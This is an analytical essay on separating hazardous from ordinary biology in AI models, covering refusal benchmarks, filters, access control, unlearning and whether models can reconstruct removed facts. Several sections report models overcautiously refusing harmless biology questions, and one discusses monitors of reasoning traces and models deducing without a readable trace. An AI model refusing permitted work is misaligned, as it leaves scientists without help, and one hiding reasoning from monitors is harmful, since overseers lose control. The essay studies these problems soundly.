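| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | 17 themes, including high-risk pathogens, weapons and the evasion of controls | Almost nobody |
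| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | 12 themes, including general methods for work with viruses | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | 24 themes, from biochemistry to the diplomacy of biological weapons | Everyone |

Ten of the 24 themes in Related Biology are close to the boundary. Their prompts cover harmless or widely known information about sensitive subjects, such as how to tell antibodies left by a vaccine from those left by an infection. The other 14 themes cover ordinary subjects such as immunology and stem cells.

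Marshall and colleagues illustrate the tiny fraction with a conceptual diagram but don't measure it. The number of prompts in each set doesn't show how large the fraction is, because the specialists wrote more prompts about hazards than about everything else. "Tiny" is a reasonable description, at least for text, because the narrowest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than 1% of web documents and still had a large effect.

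### What current models refuse

SecureBio ran the prompts ten times on each of 52 models between April and June 2026. Marshall and colleagues combine the first two sets into a single refusal score and separately report the share of Related Biology prompts each model answers. The table gives both figures as percentages for six of the models.

| Model | Catastrophe and dual-use prompts refused | Related Biology answered |
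|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4 | 76.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5 | 78.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 95–98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 98–100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1 | 98–100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6 | 98–100 |

Refusal rates differ by more than 90 percentage points between the strictest and most permissive models. Only ten of the 398 prompts in the first two sets were consistently refused by all 52 models. Developers evidently disagree about what to withhold, or about how much effort to put into withholding it.

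A model can also get a high combined score while being of little use to a legitimate expert. The ideal model for a verified virologist would refuse all of the catastrophe prompts and answer all of the dual-use ones, but it would score only 249/398, or about 63%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.4% by consistently refusing all but three of the 149 dual-use prompts. A virologist would find it nearly useless for those methods, whatever its score on Related Biology.

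Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused 33 of the harmless prompts in most of its attempts. These were 23 of the 60 prompts close to the boundary and 10 of the 84 on ordinary biology. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are too strict near the boundary, but not toward biology in general. That is broadly right, but refusing about one ordinary question in eight is still a lot, and the refusals included three of the six prompts on protein engineering.

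Results for newer models are more extreme. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refuses about 99% of the catastrophe and dual-use prompts, but on October 29 it answered only 37.3% of the Related Biology prompts. A week later it answered 56.7% of them, and its refusal rate on the riskier prompts had barely changed. Grok 4.7 answers 97–99% of the Related Biology prompts, but its refusal rate on the riskier prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month.

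Opus 5.5's improvement suggests that many of its wrongful refusals had not made it safer, at least by this measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead refused more of the riskier prompts, rising from 45.5% in May to 73.5% in July, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by about two points at most. Developers can therefore improve one score without lowering the other much, although no model in these results comes close to a perfect score on both.

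### Ordinary biology behind a filter

Most of these changes happened outside the models. Developers run separate screening programs that can block a request before the model answers, and SecureBio attributes the shifts in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to such blocks. The model itself may be able to answer a request that is wrongly blocked this way, so the block is not evidence that hazardous and ordinary skills are inseparable.

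When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, The Verge found that it refused to explain cell membranes, mitochondria or the causes of hay fever, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer nearly all of those questions. Anthropic had blocked most biology because it was concerned about biological weapons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

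Screens also make mistakes in both directions. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, using 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the published research and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and nearly every combination refused the real research more often. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the research tasks and the model declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it. This is a problem for scientists who study diseases, because they can hardly avoid words like "pathogen".

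*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes one such refusal. A researcher's colleague wanted to know how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, which lets laboratories remove the human DNA and read the microbes' DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and all four open-weight models tested answered, and the colleague, an expert in the method, scored the best answers at 85%. Overly strict screening may send scientists to models with weaker safeguards.

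Data filters catch harmless science too, and a poorly drawn boundary is harder to correct in training data than in a screen. A developer can loosen a screen within a week, as Anthropic seems to have done with Opus 5.5, but would have to retrain the model to restore text that a filter had wrongly deleted.

### A boundary drawn by topic

Catastrophe Avoidance is a list of topics. None of its themes is a skill such as reading protocols or working out why an experiment failed, so a developer who withheld the whole set would leave those skills available to everyone. In terms of the product formula, the set is a proposal about where to find the domain-specific residue. SecureBio has tested only whether models refuse to give out the information in the set. Testing whether a developer could remove it from the weights would take experiments like *Deep Ignorance* and GRAM.

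Several of the themes, such as evading export controls and choosing targets, count against the shared-task claim because they are steps in a hazardous project with no counterpart in an ordinary laboratory. But by a rough count, 110 of the 249 prompts belong to themes that academic biologists also study, such as how viruses enter cells and escape the immune system. A vaccine developer has good reasons to ask about immune escape. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing this set from training data and refusing it to all users except those who test the safeguards, so she would lose that help even after proving who she was.

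The word "tiny" can also mislead, because a small share of biology's text may be a large share of one specialist's work or of what a hazardous project needs. The reply that only a tiny fraction would be withheld also assumes that neither searching nor general skill can make up for the missing facts.

The dual-use set is the strongest support for the objection. It includes general methods for growing viruses, measuring how much virus a sample contains and isolating viruses from the environment, along with biosafety paperwork, all of which virologists do every week. In one published example, a researcher describes a virus experiment that gave an unexpected result and asks what went wrong. An example from Related Biology has the same form. A researcher is using an antibody to pull out DNA whose packaging proteins carry a chemical mark, but no DNA comes out, although the starting DNA looks fine.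 The researcher has already changed the amount of antibody and the incubation times, and asks what else to try.

Both researchers need someone to compare the result with what they expected and suggest the next test. Under BioTIER, a model would help the second researcher and refuse the first unless she is a verified scientist. This is a workable access policy, but it implies that the two requests differ in topic and require the same debugging skill.

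Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested how well models make this kind of distinction. They wrote 47 groups of three prompts. Each group keeps the task the same, for example designing a protein that binds to a target, and changes only the target. It may be an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. To see how well a model discriminates, they subtract its refusal rate on the benign prompts from its rate on the dual-use ones:

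J = refusal rate (dual-use) − refusal rate (benign)

A model that refuses 90% of the dual-use prompts and 10% of the benign ones has a J of 0.8, while one that refuses everything has a J of 0. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 best distinguished dual-use from benign prompts, with a J of 0.787, but ranked seventh for overall refusals.

Safeguards can therefore distinguish topics quite well even when the task is identical. But the dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin might become a treatment for poisoning, and a model with a perfect J of 1 would refuse to help any scientist who asked about such a protein.

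Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line" and acknowledge that experts must use judgement when placing prompts. The models' behaviour fits that description. Most of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts in one catastrophe theme, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety. The models' safeguards may have missed the theme, but some developers may also consider it less dangerous than SecureBio's specialists do.

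### Access for verified scientists

A developer can set different boundaries for different users. Under access control, the developer checks who is asking and makes dual-use knowledge available only to verified scientists. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for their dual-use set.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes how such a system might work. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and choose a form of verification for each. Basic biology might require no verification, moderately risky laboratory protocols proof of identity, and the riskiest topics a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, the system classifies it and checks whether the user has the right credentials. A removable module like GRAM's could enforce the same rule inside the model.

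For requests that a developer would otherwise refuse, verification can only help legitimate users, who can accept the refusal as before or verify themselves and get an answer. For requests that models now answer freely, it adds a burden. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but virologists could be affected far more than that average. If one user in 500 were a virologist who asked only about pathogens, and all users asked equally often, the check would affect all of the virologists' queries, which would make up only 0.2% of the total.

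Verifying a user's identity costs less than $2 by Wybitul's estimate, but it reveals little about what that person intends to do. Marshall and colleagues also expect people to share or fake credentials, and institutions to differ in how well they supervise their staff. A system that links real names to research questions could expose scientists' unpublished ideas.

Some legitimate scientists would be left out. Biosafety certificates don't exist everywhere, and an independent researcher or a student may have no institution to vouch for them. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people in countries without suitable certificates. But manual approval takes time, and a scientist whose cell cultures are dying needs advice the same day.

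OpenAI already offers a version of this for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in May 2026, describes a programme that extends access to vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence and public health. Such a programme protects some of the model's most valuable uses, but it does little for a small university laboratory in another country.

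A developer who adopts access control no longer tries to make the model itself incapable of dual-use work, except for the catastrophe set. Access control still works if dual-use skill and ordinary virology are inseparable, because it separates users rather than skills, but it can't work for open-weight models.

### When harm depends on the user

Who is asking matters because an answer that is harmless to give one person can be dangerous to give another. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), a group that includes computer scientists and lawyers, treat this as a basic reason why removing knowledge cannot make a model safe. They distinguish between what a model contains, what it produces, and what people later do with its answers. Removing knowledge changes what the model contains and may change what it produces, but it cannot control what people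 do with the answers.

Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has instructions for making a toxic molecule from another source. The model might only explain a point the user doesn't understand, or supply a missing detail that is harmless by itself. Deleting the instructions from the model would not have prevented either kind of help. Deleting everything that might contribute would remove far too much. Someone could derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from school chemistry, so a developer would have to remove that too. Bogen and colleagues therefore warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

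They do accept that some data is dangerous enough in itself to be worth removing, which is close to the purpose of BioTIER's catastrophe set. They argue that removal can't guarantee safety, but it might still lower the risk. A user who already knows the missing facts can supply them, which restores success in the product formula just as a search would. Removal therefore hinders novices but does little to stop experts.

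Access control has the opposite weakness, because experts are the people most likely to pass verification. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which its models had helped with work that could support the development of biological weapons. According to a CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026), the users were working scientists who had disguised the purpose of their research, and Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm. They might well have passed a credential check. Wybitul's system would at least record who asked for what, which could deter some people and help investigators.

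One of the five cases involved help with a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Writing grant applications is routine scientific work. A model that had lost every hazardous fact about the virus could still have improved the application from the scientist's own notes.

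## Whether a strong reasoner can work out what was removed

If the reconstruction claim is right, a capable model could work out the missing facts from its remaining scientific knowledge, without the scientist's notes.

### Rebuilding from general science

One reader made this argument in a comment on the announcement of *Deep Ignorance*. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A filter removes the text that states the hazardous knowledge or labels it as hazardous.
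2. General physics and chemistry remain, and so do scattered traces in accounts of experiments, engineering principles, fiction and news.
3. A good enough reasoner can put these together when someone describes what a thing should do.
4. It does so with the same internal circuits that make it useful for other problems.
5. Only removing all of physics and chemistry, or crippling the model's general problem-solving, would therefore prevent it.

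For a harmless example, suppose a model's training data never mentioned vacuum flasks. The model might still suggest one if asked for a bottle that keeps soup hot all day, because the data covered how heat travels and that a vacuum doesn't conduct it.

To support the point about shared circuits, the commenter cited *Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay on whether training can keep a general reasoner from deceiving people. The commenter also admitted that rebuilding lost knowledge looks a lot like innovation, which language models had been bad at and might never master. The worry was mostly about later models, which might succeed where the small ones in the experiment failed. Other readers were more confident. One thought that any model so easily kept from dangerous knowledge could not be very smart, and another pointed out that people had already worked out every existing dangerous technology.

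But people did so with laboratories, and often over decades. The fifth step also doesn't follow from the fourth alone. A developer can safely leave the circuits alone if the remaining text doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the missing facts. Whether it does depends on the kind of fact.

### Cost and monitoring

A commenter replying under Roland and colleagues' summary of GRAM, the method that puts knowledge of a field in a removable module, accepts that models may learn to re-derive what was removed. The commenter argues that removal would still help in two ways if a user gave an advanced model a large amount of virology to read. The model would have to process perhaps millions of extra tokens, which takes more compute than using knowledge it already had, and a developer hosting the model could inspect the material and intervene before the model answered.

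The extra computing needed to work out a removed fact is probably a weak barrier, because computing gets cheaper and someone who has worked out the fact once can write it down.

Monitoring is a better defence, but only for models that stay on the developer's own computers. When someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, the developer can't see the requests or the model's reasoning.

Another participant in the debate doubted that combining filtering with monitoring adds much, even for hosted models. A monitor good enough to catch a model rebuilding dangerous knowledge should also catch one recalling it, so the developer would hardly need the filter. A defender of filtering can answer that rebuilding gives a monitor more text to examine, because it takes a long prompt or a long chain of reasoning, while recall may take a single sentence.

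That answer assumes the model writes its reasoning down. Many current models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and researchers have begun to check these traces for knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. *REDaCT* (2026) counts unlearning in such models as successful only if the trace neither reveals the forgotten information nor indirectly reconstructs it. *R-TOFU* (2025) uses a language model to rate how much a trace retains, reconstructs or hints at a forgotten fact, and shows a case in which the trace still contained the targeted information after unlearning.

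That rating doesn't separate retained facts from reconstructed ones, so it can't show whether a model deduced a fact or never lost it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word "unlearning", describes a similar problem with skills, in which a model can learn a way of reasoning from worked examples and keep it after a developer has removed the examples' visible effects. Models that never saw the material therefore provide a cleaner test of reconstruction than models that have unlearned it.

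A deep enough model may also complete a short deduction without writing anything a monitor could read. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compared models that answered logic problems directly with models that wrote out the steps. On problems no harder than those in training, adding layers closed the gap between the two, but adding attention heads did not.

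### Paris from a list of distances

A model might even assemble a missing fact during training, before anyone asks it a question. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded. They gave five large cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction from the city to a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away.

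One statement gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 kilometres, which places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance to a second city narrows this to two points, and the distance to a third usually determines which is right. The statements identified the city only in combination.

The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without giving it distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. Across ten trained copies, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave 57% of its probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. An untrained copy essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt. The trained model probably worked out the location during training rather than when it was asked.

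Models also learned to state simple rules, such as "add 14", from thousands of separate inputs and outputs. In another task, they saw only individual coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of examples could reliably identify the coin. Treutlein and colleagues could still tell which coin a model had seen from the probabilities it reported after training, in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4.

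The models did much worse when the training examples mixed two functions and named neither. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, which suggests the ability grows with scale, but the two models may have differed in other ways. The researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. Their training sets were also unusually helpful, with thousands of clues to one hidden fact and little else.

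*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding by reporting that models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later. It also cites evidence that a model trained to behave in a certain way can describe that behaviour.

However, longer chains of inference are more likely to fail. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that a seemingly erased fact can often be worked out from related facts, and it represents a model's knowledge as a network in which each link has a confidence level. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is right about each link 80% of the time and that its errors are independent. It will be right about a conclusion that needs two links 64% of the time, but only 26% of the time if the conclusion needs six. At 95% per link, the six-link figure rises to 74%. Better models could therefore make long reconstructions practical quite suddenly, provided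 that none of the links has been removed.

### Chess without check

The Paris experiment added clues to a model's training. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, instead withheld a skill and measured how much of it models learned from the rest of the data. They trained small models only on chess games in which neither king was ever attacked, or in check, then showed them the first check of a new game. A player in check must deal with the attack at once.

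These models ranked the player's actual move above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. Most of what makes one reply better than another presumably applies in other positions too, so the models had learned it from those positions.

These models were worse at distinguishing legal replies from illegal ones. Marosi and Antal found pairs of boards where one of two moves was legal on the first board and only the other was legal on the second. The largest of these models, with 163 million parameters, ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for ordinary models. Another model was given ordinary games as input but was never trained to predict replies to check. It gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

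The failure was even clearer with chemical notation. SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text, uses a digit to mark where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never been trained to write the digit gave it a probability of 0.0004 and usually added another atom instead. Its input still contained such digits, so the failure was partly due to a lack of training in writing them. But no one could deduce from chemistry alone that a digit should close a ring, because that is a convention people chose.

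As the chess models trained without examples of a skill improved, they fell further behind models trained with those examples. Early on, the rest of the data contributed about 15% as much to the skill as the skill's own examples did, but later it contributed only about 1.5% as much. The trends were similar for Rathi and Radford's medical filter and for GRAM. These results are evidence against the claim that a strong reasoner can work out what was removed, at least for small models that don't reason in writing.

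However, once the missing examples were restored, the chess models relearned the rule with less than 1% of the data that a new model would need, or 3–8% counting the preparatory training steps. To test whether this head start was specific to the rule, Marosi and Antal also taught them a scrambled version of it. Both versions were about equally hard for a new model, but the partly prepared models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled version as for the original.

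The same thing happened with country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model. Its training text mentioned the capitals but included no examples of the task of naming them. At the end of training, two versions learned to name them with 1.8% and 1.1% of the data a new model would need. Learning a shuffled list, which might pair France with Lima, took 12 times as much data as learning the true one. Presumably, ordinary text links Paris to France in so many ways that the model had already partly learned the answer.

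Removing most of a whole subject did not prevent quick relearning either. Marosi and Antal filtered out 97% of the text on Rust, a programming language, and later restored it. At first, 18% of the filtered model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13% of the original run, the figures were 37% and 41%.

This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models still lagged after retraining on 300 million tokens of hazard-related papers, because those tokens amounted to only 0.055% of their original training data. Filtering was still much more durable than unlearning. Chess models that had never practised the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had once had it. If anyone can download a model, then what it learned about a removed subject from the remaining text may matter more because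 it makes retraining easier than because it provides finished answers.

### Facts that no theory contains

Chess skill, a list of distances and a notation differ in how much a model can learn about them from the text that remains. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case and is the only kind of inference that guarantees truth, from induction, which draws a general rule from repeated observations. It accepts that a capable model with enough experimental data, mathematics and computing power should in principle be able to reconstruct scientists' hypotheses. However, a filter may have removed the experimental data.

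| Missing knowledge | Harmless example | Can a model work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence of known rules | The most copies 30 rounds of PCR can make from one molecule (2³⁰, about a billion) | Yes, by calculation |
| A fact that other text implies | City 50337 is Paris | Sometimes, given enough clues |
| A measured property | How much blood *Taq* polymerase tolerates | Roughly at best, without a source or an experiment |
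| A convention or an event | The digit that closes a ring in SMILES | No, it has to read it |
| Practical judgement | Recognising healthy cells in a dish | A person has to practise |

Models trained only on old text illustrate the difference between events and explanations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested several such models on historical events. None got more than 0.1% of the events after its cut-off date right by a strict standard, or more than 0.9% by a looser one. The models were weak. They recalled only a modest fraction of earlier events, and one of the best did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on a school science test. But stronger reasoning would hardly have helped, because no one can work out from text written before 1913 who won an election decades later.

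Another model got further with an explanation because its developer gave it the evidence. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes GPT-1900, a model trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Its developer then trained it to explain why the physics of the time could not account for certain observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. It scored 0.58 on the developer's test. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that GPT-1900's instruction training used answers from modern language models, which may have passed on some modern physics. Even if they did not, the model was interpreting surprising measurements, which is much easier than predicting them.

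*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a model's knowledge is strictly confined to what its training data contained. That can't be right in general, because models have found new mathematical constructions and helped to solve open problems, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) recounts. In mathematics, though, the missing result already follows from known ones, and a computer can check the proof.

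A model cannot recover a measured fact, or check a guess at it, by reasoning alone. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* observes that a model has to go beyond what it has seen to make a discovery, and that this is also where hallucinations arise. A model that had lost the figure for *Taq* polymerase could as easily propose 0.4% as 0.004%, and could not tell by reasoning which was right.

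*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes testing reconstruction directly by removing a result and everything that leads straight to it, giving the model basic principles and tools, and using an outside checker to test whether the model has derived the result. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with computer science algorithms came close to this. But the proposed checkers are proof assistants and hidden sets of program tests, which can't verify laboratory facts.

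### Adding a search engine or a laboratory

Missing measurements mainly limit a model that has only its memory to rely on. Most measurements in ordinary science are published, and a model that can search may find them in seconds. In the open-book test, filtered models given the right abstract did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

Anthropic gave models' ability to search for information as one reason for not relying on filtering to prevent chemical and biological misuse. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, wrote that filtering out only very specific weapons-related information had a fairly small effect on what models could do in those fields. A broader filter would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. Wei expected filtering to become less effective as models relied more on their own research and less on what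 they had learned in training.

This is important support for the inseparability objection because it comes from a developer that had looked into the question. But Wei gave no figures, and a member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that too much was missing to judge the result, including how careful the filter was, which tests Anthropic used and whether it had replaced the deleted text with harmless biology. A small effect also doesn't show that models rebuilt the facts, since the filter may have missed them.

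Experiments can supply some facts that a search doesn't find. Suppose the ecologist wants to run PCR on a bird's blood and neither she nor her model knows how much blood *Taq* polymerase tolerates. They couldn't work out the limit by reasoning alone, but she could estimate it in an afternoon by testing five tubes containing 20%, 2%, 0.2%, 0.02% and 0.002% blood. The first four would fail and the last might give a band, which would put the limit close to the published 0.004%.

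General skill makes such searches much shorter. If an experiment has six conditions with five plausible settings each, trying every combination takes 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. Adjusting one condition at a time takes at most 30, provided the conditions don't affect each other. At one run a week, the search takes about seven months instead of 300 years. The objection is right in this case, because good debugging makes up for missing knowledge.

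The shortcut works only if results improve gradually. If any wrong setting means no product at all, the ecologist learns nothing from changing one condition until the other five are right, so she has to go back to trying combinations. A model that had kept the relevant facts could narrow down the settings before she started.

Someone also has to run the experiments well enough to trust a negative result. In Hong and colleagues' trial, few novices completed the core laboratory tasks, even with models that still had the relevant biology knowledge. A novice who gets no band can't easily tell whether a setting was wrong or the pipette was badly filled, and so may learn very little from even a well-planned series of tests.
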